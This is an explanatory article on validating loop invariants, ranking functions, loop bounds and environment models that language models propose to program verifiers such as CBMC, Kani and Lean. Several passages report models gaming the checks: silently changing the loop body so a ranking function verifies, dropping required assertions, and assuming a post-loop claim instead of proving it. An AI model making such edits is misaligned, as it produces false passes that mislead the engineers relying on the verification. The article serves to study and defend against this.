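# Checking loop bounds, specifications and proofs written by language models when nothing certifies them as correct

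## What a language model proposes to a verifier, and what the verifier takes on trust

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended on every input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A verifier is a tool that automates most of this proof. Someone must first state in a formal language what the program must do, and usually also has to add hints about its loops and assumptions about the code around it. Similarly, in machine-checked mathematics, a mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step.

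Specialists used to write these formal texts slowly, by hand. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of 1,500 lines of verified code per person-month at Amazon Web Services. Language models now do some of this writing. In *HarnessLLM* (2026), for example, a model writes the small set-up programs that Kani, a verifier for Rust, needs before it can check anything, and repairs each draft until it compiles. Compiling does not show that the set-up accurately represents the real program.

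An artifact here is any formal text that a language model gives to a verifier. For some artifacts, the verifier is an oracle, meaning a procedure that reliably settles whether an output is correct. For example, it rejects a false proof step however plausible the wording. Other artifacts enter the analysis unchecked.

### A loop that runs once too often

The C function below is a simplified version of an example by Amusuo and colleagues.

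```c
void process_record(uint8_t *dst) {
    size_t n = get_record_count();     /* can return 10 */
    for (size_t i = 0; i <= n; ++i)    /* should be i < n */
        dst[i] = handle_record(i);
}
```

The caller passes in `dst`, the address of a 10-byte buffer whose valid positions are `dst[0]` to `dst[9]`. The function calls `get_record_count` to get the number of records and stores one byte for each. The loop runs one time too many because its comparison is `<=` instead of `<`. When `n` is 10, it runs eleven times, and the last pass writes to `dst[10]`, one byte past the end of the buffer. C does not prevent this write. A test exposes the defect only if it supplies ten records, and even then the extra byte may do no visible damage.

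A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do. Here it only needs to say that `i` is smaller than the size of the buffer at every write. Many verifiers insert such checks automatically. A fuller specification has a precondition, which must hold at every call to the function (`dst` points to at least ten writable bytes), and a postcondition, which the function guarantees when it returns (the first `n` bytes hold the processed records). No tool can supply the postcondition unprompted, because it depends on what the programmer wanted.

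Loops are the awkward part, because the number of passes varies. One remedy is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every iteration. Suppose someone has corrected the comparison to `i < n`. Then `i ≤ n ≤ 10` is an invariant that does the job. It holds at the start, when `i` is 0 and `n` is at most 10. If it holds before a pass, in which `i < n`, it still holds after `i` has grown by one. And during the pass `i < n ≤ 10` keeps the write inside the buffer. Three short checks cover any number of iterations. The general rule, for a loop with condition G, body B and invariant I, is:

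from {I ∧ G} B {I}, conclude {I} while G do B {I ∧ ¬G}

The notation {X} S {Y} means that if X holds before S runs, and S finishes, then Y holds afterwards. The rule does not establish whether the loop ends. To prove that it does, a verifier needs a ranking function, a quantity that falls with every iteration and cannot fall forever, such as `n - i` in the corrected loop.

The other remedy is to set a loop bound, the largest number of times the loop body may run in the analysis. The verifier replaces the loop with that many copies of its body, each inside an `if` that tests the loop condition, as described in the CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*. (CProver is the family of tools around CBMC, a verifier for C.) The analysis needs a bound of at least 11 to reach the bad write in the faulty loop. With a bound of 5, it covers only `dst[0]` to `dst[4]`. The verifier can add an unwinding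 assertion after the last copy, a check that fails if the real loop could run further.

Bounds are easier to write than invariants but can take a long time to check. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, tried both on a loop that computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. With a bound of 94, one more than the loop can ever need, checking that the result divides both inputs did not finish within an hour. With an invariant, checking the weaker claim that the result is positive took 0.54 seconds.

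A whole program is usually too large to analyse at once, so engineers verify a piece of it and describe the rest. For `process_record` the description could look like this:

```c
size_t get_record_count(void) {        /* stub */
    size_t r = nondet_size_t();        /* any value at all */
    __CPROVER_assume(r <= 10);         /* ...up to 10 */
    return r;
}

void harness(void) {
    uint8_t dst[10];
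    process_record(dst);
}
```

The function `harness` is the verification harness, a small program that sets up inputs and assumptions and then calls the code under verification. The new `get_record_count` is a stub, a simple replacement for a function whose real code is not analyzed. Its `assume` line discards every execution in which the condition is false. Together, the harness and the stub form the environment model, which is the set of assumptions about callers, inputs and called functions. Here, the buffer is assumed to be exactly ten bytes long and the count to be at most 10. There is also an unwritten assumption that `get_record_count` changes nothing else in memory.

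### The bounded model checking query

Bounded model checking is the technique behind CBMC and Kani. It is an exhaustive search for a violation among executions in which each loop runs at most a fixed number of times. The verifier asks one question: is there an execution allowed by the bound b and the environment model M that violates the property P? Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, write it as a formula about an execution τ:

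Φ(τ) = E(τ) ∧ ¬P(τ), where E encodes the executions possible under b and M

After unrolling the loops, the tool turns the remaining program into a set of equations, one for each assignment, combines them with the negation of the properties, and passes the resulting formula to a constraint solver. If some τ makes the formula true, the solver's values describe a concrete execution that violates a property. If no τ does, the properties hold for every execution in E, but the result doesn't cover executions outside E.

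The effect shows up when the faulty loop stays the same and only the choices around it change.

| Loop bound | Stub allows `n` to be | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | at most 10 | counterexample | `n` = 10 leads to a write to `dst[10]` |
| 11 | at most 9 | success | the loop stops after `dst[9]` |
| 5, no unwinding assertion | at most 10 | success | the analysis stops after `dst[4]` |

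Both successes are false passes, meaning that they do not hold for the real program. An unwinding assertion would expose the short bound in the last row, but it would not expose the false pass in the row above, because with `n` at most 9 the loop does end within eleven iterations. Amusuo and colleagues built their example around two stubs that differ by a single character, one that masks the defect and one that reveals it.

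Loose models cause the opposite problem, false alarms, which are reported violations that cannot happen in the real program. If the comparison is correct but the stub may return any number, the verifier reports a write to `dst[10]` with `n` equal to 11, even though the real `get_record_count` never returns 11. Engineers sensibly respond to false alarms by adding assumptions, but this is also how models usually become too tight.

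### Proof assistants and their kernels

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check. In Lean, which is used for both mathematics and software verification, the user states a theorem and then builds the proof with tactics, which are commands that simplify an expression, split a problem into cases or run a long automatic search. Each tactic has to produce a proof term, which is a complete derivation in Lean's small core language. This process is the same whether the theorem is about prime numbers or the function `process_record`.

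The kernel is the small program that makes the final check of these terms. A bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, since the kernel still has to accept the term that the tactic produced. This design is called the de Bruijn criterion. *What is the kernel?* quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala as saying that a reader can ignore possible bugs in the search for a proof and rely on the checker that examines the result. This suits language models, because it is hard to audit how they arrive at a proof. However, the kernel's acceptance shows only that the proof follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and in whatever the file imports.

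### Proved, assumed, or setting the goal

The effect of an error depends on how the tool uses the artifact that contains it. The tool must prove any loop invariant, ranking function or proof step it is given. Suppose a model proposes the invariant `i < 10` for the faulty loop. The invariant holds at the start, but it fails after a pass that begins with `i` at 9 and `n` at 10, because the loop condition is true and `i` becomes 10. The verifier rejects the invariant and the run fails. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) likewise describes a hallucinated invariant as something a sound verifier rejects, with the caveat that it can still mislead a developer who reads it and skips the check.

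A mistake in this group wastes time but does not lead to a false result being accepted, provided the verifier itself has no bugs. The check is sound, meaning that it never accepts something false, though it may reject or fail to decide something true. For example, Delmas and colleagues settled for their weaker claim about the greatest common divisor because the solver could not prove the stronger one, even though their invariant implies it. A failed run may therefore mean a wrong invariant, a wrong program or a weak solver, and the result "failed" does not show which.

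The tool assumes preconditions, stubs, and loop bounds without an unwinding assertion, so an error in any of them can yield a false pass. CBMC's *Proof harnesses* training material gives the example of a function that requires a positive number from the network. Verification fails with a stub that returns any integer. The writer then supposes that the network sends only positive numbers and adds that assumption to the stub. Verification now succeeds, but it hasn't checked what the network really sends. CBMC can also add assumptions that nobody wrote. When a program calls a function whose code is absent, CBMC issues a warning and treats the function as one that returns an arbitrary value and changes nothing else. CBMC's *Proof assumptions* describes this as a serious assumption because few C functions behave that way.

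Deductive verifiers and proof assistants have their own ways of accepting statements without proof. Verus, another verifier for Rust, does so when a statement carries a tag such as `assume` or `admit`. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) reproduces a model-written proof for a function that reports whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The proof had to show, after the loop, that every number had passed the test, but the model assumed this instead of proving it. Verus would have accepted the same assumption after a loop that examined no numbers. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean flags a theorem that uses `sorry` directly, but according to its manual, the marks of a finished proof still appear on a theorem that depends on an earlier one containing `sorry`.

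The same information can be assumed in one set-up and proved in another. Kani, for example, offers two ways to replace a called function. With a plain stub, it relies on the user to supply a fair stand-in, and Delmas and colleagues call the result conditional. With a verified contract, Kani first proves that the real function meets its postcondition whenever its precondition holds. When verifying the caller, it checks that the caller meets the precondition and then uses only the postcondition in place of the function. Both methods are common. Across 2,005 verification artifacts from 24 open-source projects, Kolyakov and colleagues found input preconditions in 63% and models of called functions in 31.2%. About half of those function models were verified contracts.

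Specifications and theorem statements define what is to be proved, so an error in one can produce a correct proof of the wrong claim. If a model writes the safety property for `process_record` as `i <= 10` at every write, the faulty loop satisfies it, even when the loop bound is large enough, the stub is accurate and every step of the proof is valid. The Lean manual makes the same distinction for mathematics, separating the question "does the theorem have a valid proof" from what the statement means.

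Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, calls the two questions conformance and fidelity. Conformance is whether the program satisfies a formal reading of a requirement, and standard tools can decide it. Fidelity is whether that reading means what the original prose means. No procedure can decide fidelity, because the original is in ordinary language, but one concrete example can show that it fails. For the property above, that example is a write to `dst[10]`. The formal reading permits the write, but anyone who knows the buffer has ten bytes can see that it should not.

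### The oracle problem

Much of the earlier work on language models and verification dealt with artifacts that the tool proves. Amusuo and colleagues list generating proof tactics and inferring loop invariants among the tasks with a clear test of success, since the output can be kept if verification succeeds. In their own system, a model helps choose which functions to include, how far to unroll each loop and what to assume about the surroundings. They argue that this is a harder oracle problem because successful verification is not sufficient. Unjustified choices can make verification succeed without providing the intended guarantee.

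Verification succeeds when no execution satisfies the formula Φ. A tighter model M leaves fewer executions to search, and so does a smaller bound b if no unwinding assertion guards it. A weaker property P leaves fewer violations to find. Each of these changes can turn a failure into a success, but not the reverse. A system that has a language model revise its artifacts until the run succeeds therefore rewards wrong edits of these kinds along with right ones. The limiting case is an assumption that no execution satisfies, such as `assume(false)`. Verification is then vacuous, meaning it succeeds only because no relevant case was left to check. The CProver manual's *Modeling with Assumptions* leaves it to the user to make sure that some value meets each assumed condition.

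People face the same problem when they write harnesses by hand. A proof that covers network packets of up to 1,024 bytes does not apply to larger ones, whether a person or a model chose the limit. Amusuo and colleagues write that their generated harnesses give the same form of guarantee as expert-written ones, namely that no execution within the chosen scope, bounds and assumptions violates the property. Their system gives the model small tasks and validates each answer before using it. They describe automatically judging whether the assumptions are correct as an open problem.

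## Checking loop invariants and termination arguments

Loop invariants and ranking functions are easy cases of the oracle problem because the verifier proves each one before relying on it. A model can therefore guess as often as the computing budget allows.

Guessing a loop invariant is harder than checking one. No algorithm finds a suitable invariant for every program, but checking a proposed one comes down to three questions that an automatic solver can often settle in seconds. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, models can often produce plausible candidates from the program text alone because they have seen a lot of annotated code and specification languages in training.

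### Three conditions on an invariant

The loop below moves `n` from `x` to `y` one unit at a time. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues, 2023) reproduces this benchmark program.

```c
unsigned int n = unknown_uint();     /* any value */
unsigned int x = n, y = 0;
while (x > 0) {
    x--;
    y++;
}
assert(y == n);                      /* the goal */
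```

Write P for what holds just before the loop (`x = n` and `y = 0`), G for the loop condition, B for the body and Q for the goal. An invariant I proves the goal if it meets these conditions:

- **Entry:** P ⇒ I. The invariant is true when the loop starts.
- **Preservation:** {I ∧ G} B {I}. If it is true before a pass, it is true after the pass.
- **Exit:** I ∧ ¬G ⇒ Q. Once the loop stops, the invariant implies the goal.

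The candidate `x + y = n` meets all of them. At entry the sum is `n + 0`. Each pass takes 1 from `x` and adds 1 to `y`, so the sum stays the same. At exit `x` is not above 0, and since it is unsigned it must be 0, so `y = n`.

That last step depends on the type of `x`. If `x` were a signed integer, exiting the loop would only imply `x ≤ 0`, and `x = -1`, `y = n + 1` would satisfy the invariant but not the goal. For the signed version, Kamath and colleagues use the invariant `x + y = n ∧ x ≥ 0`.

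Now suppose the model proposes `y ≤ n`. This is true throughout every real run, but it is too weak, because at exit it allows `y` to be 3 when `n` is 5. On its own it also fails preservation, because the state `x = 1`, `y = 5`, `n = 5` satisfies both the candidate and the loop condition, and one more pass makes `y` 6. No real run reaches that state, but the verifier cannot rule it out because the invariant is all it may assume about earlier passes. Many true statements fail the preservation check, and an invariant that passes it is called inductive.

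The candidate `y ≥ 1` is true after every pass but false at entry.

| Candidate | True at entry | Body preserves it | Gives `y = n` at exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x + y = n` | yes | yes | yes |
| `y ≤ n` | yes | no: `x = 1, y = 5, n = 5` | no: `x = 0, y = 3, n = 5` |
| `y ≥ 1` | no: `y = 0` | yes, unless `y` overflows | no: `x = 0, y = 3, n = 5` |

### Proved, refuted or unknown

Verifiers usually pass these conditions to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. *Loop Invariant Generation* (Bharti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which the tool negates a condition and has the solver, in this case Z3, try to satisfy the negation. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no values break the condition, so the condition is proved. If it returns "satisfiable", it also supplies a counterexample, a set of values that break the condition.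 The solver can also return "unknown" or run out of time, which leaves the candidate unproved even though it may be true.

A counterexample rules out the candidate invariant, but it doesn't show that the program is wrong. In one of Bharti and colleagues' examples, a model proposed `sn = i - 1`. Z3 refuted it with `i = 0`, `size = -2`, `sn = -1`. These values satisfy the candidate, and the loop has stopped because `i` exceeds `size`, but the goal requires `sn` to be 0. The model then added `i ≥ 1` and an upper bound on `i`, which exclude this state, and Z3 accepted the new version.

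### Keeping the valid part of a bad set

A model often returns several clauses, some right and some wrong. Rejecting the whole answer would waste the right ones. Flanagan and Leino (2001), in *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, published an algorithm that keeps whatever can be saved. Adapted to loop invariants, it works like this:

1. Check every candidate for entry and preservation, assuming all the remaining candidates at the start of the pass.
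2. Delete the candidates that fail, and go back to step 1.
3. When none fails, check whether the survivors together imply the goal.

Houdini starts with the three candidates from the table. In the first round, `y ≥ 1` fails at entry, so Houdini deletes it. This time Houdini keeps `y ≤ n`, because `x + y = n` and `x > 0` together mean that `y` is below `n`, so `y + 1` is at most `n`. In the second round, both remaining candidates pass, and `x + y = n` gives the goal.

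If the model had not proposed `x + y = n`, Houdini would have deleted `y ≤ n` as well, leaving no clauses. Deleting a clause therefore shows only that the other candidates did not support it, not that it is false. A user who wants to improve the set needs to know why each clause was deleted, so *ExplainHoudini* presents a method for explaining each deletion in terms of the other candidates.

Each round of pruning deletes at least one candidate clause, so there are at most as many solver runs as candidates. Trying every subset would take exponentially many runs. Pruning can't let a false invariant through, because the final set has to pass every check.

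Kamath and colleagues combined this pruning with GPT-4 in a system called Loopy, an early test of language models on the problem. They tested it on 469 C programs and collected 15 answers for each. Loopy verified 293 programs when a single answer had to be correct on its own. Pooling the answers and pruning the pool raised this to 383, and asking the model for repairs raised it to 398. So GPT-4 was better at finding the parts of an invariant than at writing a complete one. Ultimate Automizer, a verifier that finds invariants without a language model, solved 430 programs, but it failed on the loop above, one of 31 programs that only Loopy solved.

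### Valid but useless invariants

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, argue that newer models need less rescuing. Their system asks the model for a single invariant q and then runs two queries at the same time:

- Is q true in every execution of the program?
- Does the goal hold in a copy of the program that assumes q?

A verifier can check a loop invariant proposed by a model with two queries. The validity query checks whether the invariant holds in the original program, and the other checks whether the goal holds in a copy of the program that assumes the invariant. If the verifier proves both, the goal holds in the original program. If it refutes the goal in the copy, the goal is also false in the original, because an assumption can only remove executions. Any other combination is inconclusive. Without the validity query, a model could propose `false`, and every goal would hold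 vacuously in the copy.

The query about the goal measures how useful an invariant is. In one example, the goal is `x ≠ 700`. The invariant `x > 0` is true but doesn't help prove the goal, while "`x` leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" is enough to prove it because 700 is a multiple of 7.

The verifier confirmed invariants proposed by OpenAI's gpt-5.2 for 710 of 866 programs. But with a limit of 60 seconds, the proposals let it solve only 21 programs that it could not solve alone, and with 500 seconds only one. This is partly because Wei and colleagues were mainly measuring speed and concentrated on programs that the verifier can solve by itself in time.

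Most of the failures were timeouts. In a separate breakdown for gpt-5.2, the verifier refuted 56 invariants, while one or both queries timed out in 490 cases. Wei and colleagues then examined 50 timeouts by hand, drawn from their three best models:

| What they found | Cases |
|---|---|
| The invariant repeated the goal, exactly or nearly | 23 |
| The invariant was trivial, such as a simple bound | 9 |
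| The invariant was wrong | 7 |
| The invariant was right, but the program's own assertion was false | 6 |
| The invariant was strong, but the proof was still too hard | 5 |

A verifier timeout is weak evidence against a candidate invariant. In one case, the model proposed `c == y` for two variables that both start at 0 and grow by 1 in every pass. The invariant clearly holds, but the loop also sums fifth powers, and the verifier timed out.

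### Feedback after a failed check

After a refutation, the system can tell the model what went wrong. Older models seldom repaired an invariant even with this feedback. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, gave two models 420 incorrect invariants each to repair. GPT-4o (May 2024 version) repaired 6% when the message named only the failed condition and 16% when it included the counterexample values. Mistral-large repaired 4% and 7%. In one case GPT-4o changed its invariant to handle `n = -1`, changed it again when the new one failed at `n = -2`, and eventually returned to the invariant it had started from.

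Writing invariants from scratch went better, with a top success rate of 78% for GPT-4o. But a problem counted as solved if at least one of 50 answers was correct, and earlier work had already found a valid invariant for every problem. The 78% also excludes the 53% of prompts that exceeded the model's length limit.

*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents LORIS, a system that looks for the mistake in the model's reasoning. When a check fails, LORIS requires the model to write a step-by-step proof of the failed condition. A separate session translates the steps into logical implications, and an SMT solver tests each one. LORIS then gives the model feedback on which step was wrong.

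One example is a loop in which `j` counts from 1 to `m` and each pass adds 1 to `a` or subtracts 1 from it. The goal is to prove that `a` ends between `-m` and `m`. ChatGPT-4o proposed the invariants that `a` lies between `-(j-1)` and `j-1` and that `j ≥ 1`. Both are true, but they don't rule out `j` being far above `m` at exit. When told only that the invariants were correct but insufficient, the model replaced its bound on `a` with the goal itself, which fails preservation. LORIS instead asked the model for a proof. The model wrote that the loop ends with `j > m` and therefore `j = m + 1`, and the solver showed that this doesn't follow. After being told this, the model added the missing clause `j ≤ m + 1`.

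With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs in at least one of five runs, and 93.1% of all runs succeeded. About 41% of the successful runs needed feedback. The translation step is unreliable. Li, Yan and colleagues judged 90 of a sample of 108 translated steps to be correct. But a bad translation only leads to bad advice, because Frama-C, a verifier for C, makes the final check on the invariant.

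These success rates go out of date quickly. In the same year as the GPT-4o study, Bharti and colleagues reported that three of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, solved all 133 programs of an older benchmark, and that o1 solved each one with its first proposal. The benchmarks differ, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the 16% repair rate is a poor guide to newer models. Model size still matters. King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, tested models small enough to run on an ordinary computer on 472 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Gemma-4-E4B verified 8.1% of them as supplied and 50.8% after special training. King and Koutavas also point out that nobody can now reproduce early GPT-4 results, because OpenAI withdrew the model from its programming interface in 2026.

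All of these percentages measure how often a good guess turns up. None of them measures how often a wrong invariant gets accepted.

### RAINFALL and ranking functions

An invariant can meet every condition even if the loop never ends. Deleting both statements from the body of the first loop gives `while (x > 0) {}`, which runs forever unless `n` is 0. The invariant `x = n ∧ y = 0` still meets every condition, because the loop can exit only when `n = 0`, and then `y = n`. A ranking function is used to prove that a loop ends.

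Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, built RAINFALL, a system in which a model proposes ranking functions for C programs. They explain it with this loop, where `x` and `y` can start at any integer:

```c
while (x > 0) {
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
}
```

While `y` is negative, `x` grows. From `x = 5` and `y = -2`, the values of `x` are 5, 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and -2, where the loop stops. No single linear function ax + by + c is a ranking function for this loop. Each pass lowers the function by ay − b, which is positive for every y only if a is 0. In that case b must be negative, so the function drops below zero for large y while the loop may still be running.

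A function with two phases, (−y, x), solves this problem. Each pass must have an active component, one that is at least 0 at the start and falls during the pass. Any component before it must already be negative and stay negative. While `y ≤ 0`, the active component is −y. Once `y` is positive, −y stays negative and `x` becomes the active component, falling by at least 1 in each pass. The loop ends once `x` is negative because its condition is then false.

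RAINFALL turns the search into a matter of filling gaps in the program. The model declares variables for the ranking values, saves the old values, computes the new ones and writes assertions about them. In slightly shortened form, a correct answer looks like this:

```c
int old1, old2, new1 = -y, new2 = x;
while (x > 0) {
    old1 = new1;  old2 = new2;
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
    new1 = -y;    new2 = x;
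    assert((old1 >= 0 && old1 > new1) ||
           (old1 < 0 && new1 < 0 && old2 >= 0 && old2 > new2));
    assert(new2 >= 0 || !(x > 0));
}
```

The system then checks that the original program is unchanged, that all the required assertions are present, and that a verifier can prove them. Li, Hu and colleagues use three faulty answers to the same problem to show why each check is necessary.

In one answer, the model replaced `x = x - y` with `x = x - 1` without saying so and proposed `x` as the ranking function, which is valid for the altered loop. RAINFALL detects the change by removing the lines the model added and comparing the remaining structure with the original.

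Another answer had the right function, (−y, x), but left out `old2 > new2`, the requirement that `x` falls in the second phase. The remaining assertions are true, so the verifier would have proved them, but they would also be true of a loop that adds `y` to `x` whenever `y` is positive, and that loop can run forever. RAINFALL compares the assertions with a fixed template for each type of ranking function and reports any missing part.

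In another answer, the model left the program unchanged and included every assertion, but proposed (−y, x − 2). The verifier found a counterexample in which one pass of the loop leads from `x = 1, y = 1` to `x = 0, y = 2`. Both components are −1 before the pass, so neither is active, and the assertion fails. Given the counterexample, the model proposed (−y, x), which passed.

| Model's answer | Program unchanged | Assertions complete | Assertions proved |
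|---|---|---|---|
| `x`, with `x = x - 1` in the loop | **no** | yes | yes |
| (−y, x), one condition missing | yes | **no** | yes |
| (−y, x − 2) | yes | yes | **no** |
| (−y, x) | yes | yes | yes |

Each faulty answer would have passed the other two checks. Such errors occur in practice. Across 170 programs, the comparison with the original caught 3, the template check caught 16 and the verifier caught 5, so a system that relied only on the verifier would have missed most of them.

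Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved that 333 of 358 programs terminate. Loopy, using the same model, proved 314, and PROTON, the winner of the 2026 termination competition, proved 311. LIFT asks a model for loop bounds instead of exact ranking functions, which its developers considered too error-prone. On the 170 programs LIFT could run on, it solved 140 and RAINFALL solved 161. Every program in the test set terminates, so these results measure how often RAINFALL finds a proof. They don't measure whether it would wrongly accept a loop that runs forever, which depends on its checks.

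Li, Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Change | Programs proved | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Model learns only that its answer failed | 155 of 170 | 161 |
| Model starts afresh each time, with the diagnosis but not its old answer | 159 of 170 | 161 |
| No worked examples in the prompt, one attempt only | 140 of 170 | 145 |
| Model names the function, and the system writes the code and assertions | 326 of 358 | 333 |

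The change in the last row lowered the total by seven programs, but a model that only names a function cannot alter the program or leave out an assertion. The change seems worthwhile for anyone who cares more about trust than about coverage.

They did not try removing any of the three checks, because the system would then be unsound and someone would have to verify its answers by hand. Some of its failures were again due to the verifier's time limit. Of nine unsolved programs they examined, three had a valid ranking function that the verifier confirmed when given 600 seconds instead of 60.

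### What remains trusted

A proved invariant or ranking function applies to the original program only if the annotations haven't changed that program. In C, `x == 5` compares `x` with 5 but `x = 5` changes `x`, so a careless assertion can alter the program it is supposed to describe. Quokka rejects any proposed invariant that contains an assignment or an increment, and RAINFALL allows only expressions without side effects in its ranking values. An extra `assume` in the code would also change the program being checked.

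The list of obligations must also be complete, and the tool must send them to the solver correctly. Each negated condition on an invariant has to be a separate query. If a script asserts all three at once, the negated entry condition requires I to be false in the same state where the negated preservation condition requires it to be true. No state satisfies both, so the solver would return "unsatisfiable" every time and the script would accept every candidate.

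Finally, the solver and the verifier around it must be correct. Wei and colleagues prove that Quokka's conclusions are sound, but the proof assumes a verifier that is never wrong when it gives a definite answer. Akhond and colleagues also assumed that their copy of Z3 was correct. SMT solvers are much larger programs than a proof assistant's kernel, and nothing in these systems rechecks their answers.

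A termination proof also depends on how the verifier models the program. RAINFALL handles programs with a single `while` loop and treats integers as unbounded. In the example, a very negative `y` can push `x` past the largest value a C integer can hold, and the C standard does not define what happens then. The termination proof does not cover such runs, so a separate check has to rule out overflow.

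## Checking loop bounds

Verifiers prove an invariant before relying on it, but they use a loop bound as given. If a language model proposes even one bound that is too small, the verifier can therefore pass a program that has a defect. The verifier can also prove that the bound is large enough for some loops, but for others that proof takes too much computation, and the bound remains a guess about how many iterations it would take for a defect to appear.

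### The pass that exposes the overflow

The faulty version of `process_record` uses the comparison `i <= n` and a ten-byte buffer. Suppose the stub lets `n` take any value up to 10, as the real `get_record_count` does, and only the bound changes.

| Passes analyzed | Positions written | Overflow found | Could the loop go on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | `dst[0]` to `dst[4]` | no | yes |
| 10 | `dst[0]` to `dst[9]` | no | yes, if `n` is 10 |
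| 11 | `dst[0]` to `dst[10]` | yes | no |

Any bound up to ten hides the defect, which first occurs on the next pass. Ten is the obvious choice because there are at most ten records and ten bytes to hold them, so anyone who derives the bound from what the loop is supposed to do will miss the defect.

A small bound also limits what CBMC checks after the loop. CBMC drops every execution that needs more passes than the bound allows, so with a bound of five passes it analyzes the code after this loop only for `n` up to 4. The CProver manual gives an extreme example, a loop of 10,000 passes followed by `assert(0)`, which fails whenever a run reaches it. With a small bound, the analysis never reaches the assertion. The option `--partial-loops` lets the analysis leave a loop early and continue, but some of the resulting counterexamples cannot happen in the real program.

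### Unwinding assertions

The last column of the table asks a question that the verifier can answer. With a bound of two passes and an unwinding assertion, the loop turns into this:

```c
size_t i = 0;
if (i <= n) {
    dst[i] = handle_record(i);  ++i;        /* pass 1 */
    if (i <= n) {
        dst[i] = handle_record(i);  ++i;    /* pass 2 */
        assert(!(i <= n));                  /* unwinding assertion */
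    }
}
```

The solver checks the new assertion like any other property, by searching for an execution that breaks it. Here it finds one at `n = 2`, where `i` is 2 after two passes and the loop condition is still true.

If the solver finds no such execution, every run that the environment model allows exits the loop within the available copies. The unrolled program then has the same executions as the original, so the two satisfy the same properties and a larger bound would not change the result. The passing assertion also proves that the loop ends, without a ranking function.

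The result covers only the runs that the environment model allows, so a stub that wrongly limits `n` to 9 still hides the overflow.

A failed unwinding assertion means the bound is too small for the modeled inputs, but it doesn't show whether the program is correct. Kani's *Loops, unwinding, and bounds* demonstrates this on a Rust function with the same off-by-one error and a ten-element buffer. With a bound of 1, Kani reports one failed check, the unwinding assertion, and lists the other 66 as undetermined. The unwinding assertion still fails with a bound of 10. With a bound of 11 it passes, and Kani reports the out-of-bounds access.

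The unwinding assertion also catches outdated bounds. The bound of 94 that Delmas and colleagues used for the greatest common divisor is based on the largest Fibonacci number below 2⁶⁴, so switching to wider integers would require recalculating it. If someone made that change but kept the old bound, the assertion would fail.

According to Debian's *cbmc* manual page, CBMC has added unwinding assertions by default since version 6.0. The option `--no-unwinding-assertions` turns them off, so a reviewer of a model-written harness should look for it in the build file. CBMC can't combine these assertions with `--cover`, the option that measures which code the analysis reaches, so a coverage run doesn't use them to warn that a bound is too short. Certora's *Loop Unrolling* describes another verifier with a similar default, which reports any execution that runs past the bound as a violation.

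### What the number counts

CBMC's `--unwind` setting must be one larger than the number of passes it is meant to cover. CBMC's *What is loop unwinding?* explains that `--unwind K` counts checks of the loop condition. A loop whose body runs B times checks its condition B + 1 times, because the last check ends the loop. The corrected version of `process_record` makes at most ten passes, so it needs a setting of 11. The faulty version makes up to eleven passes and needs 12 for its unwinding assertion to pass.

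An `--unwind` setting of 11 should already expose the bad write. The equations that CBMC prints for `--unwind 2` contain two copies of the loop body, so a setting of 11 should include the final pass and omit only the check after it. Kani, which runs CBMC, also finds its overflow at 11.

The companion tool `goto-instrument` interprets the same option as the number of passes, so copying a setting from it into CBMC loses one condition check. This causes an easily diagnosed failure if unwinding assertions are on, but if they are off, CBMC reports success without indicating that the loop could have continued.

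According to Kani's tutorial, `break` and `continue` can raise the required bound by two or three. A model calculating a bound from source code can easily be off by that much. Adding a few passes is always safe, but it can be slow if the loop body is large.

CBMC can sometimes unroll a loop fully without being given a bound. It simplifies the loop condition after each pass and stops when the condition reduces to false, as it does for a loop from 0 to 9. In `process_record`, the limit `n` comes from a stub and has no fixed value, so someone has to supply the bound.

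### Loops with no fixed limit

*Loop unwinding*, a CBMC training page, describes a program that creates an array of arbitrary length, fills it with zeros in one loop and checks the zeros in another. CBMC reports success with `--unwind 11` and no unwinding assertions, but verification fails when those assertions are added. Raising the bound doesn't help, because the array can always be longer.

A C or Rust integer has a largest value, so a loop that counts up to it has a finite bound, but that bound is too large to be useful in practice. The Kani documentation on loop contracts gives the example of a loop that counts down from an arbitrary 64-bit number. Unrolling it would require about 18 quintillion copies of the loop body.

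Engineers usually respond by limiting the input. The Rust harness above assumes that `length` is at most 10, so a bound of 11 is enough for the corrected function. CBMC's documentation recommends keeping the two numbers consistent by defining one constant, `LENGTH`, in the build file. The harness assumes that the input is shorter than `LENGTH`, and the build file passes `LENGTH` as the unwinding limit. This limit is enough because a loop over at most `LENGTH - 1` elements checks its condition at most `LENGTH` times.

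The unwinding assertion now passes, but the limit has become an assumption in the environment model, and the unwinding assertion doesn't test assumptions. For `process_record`, the assumption `n <= 10` is justified as long as the real `get_record_count` never returns more than 10. A limit chosen only to make the run finish leaves every longer input unchecked. Kani's tutorial reports that its small example takes 3.8 seconds with a limit of 100, but warns that some proofs become slow at five passes, while parser bugs often appear only on inputs longer than 10 to 20 characters.

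### Bounds written as formulas

A bound can also be a formula over the inputs. The faulty loop makes `n + 1` passes, whatever `n` is. To check this claim, a tool can add a counter:

```c
size_t passes = 0;
for (size_t i = 0; i <= n; ++i) {
    ++passes;
    assert(passes <= n + 1);
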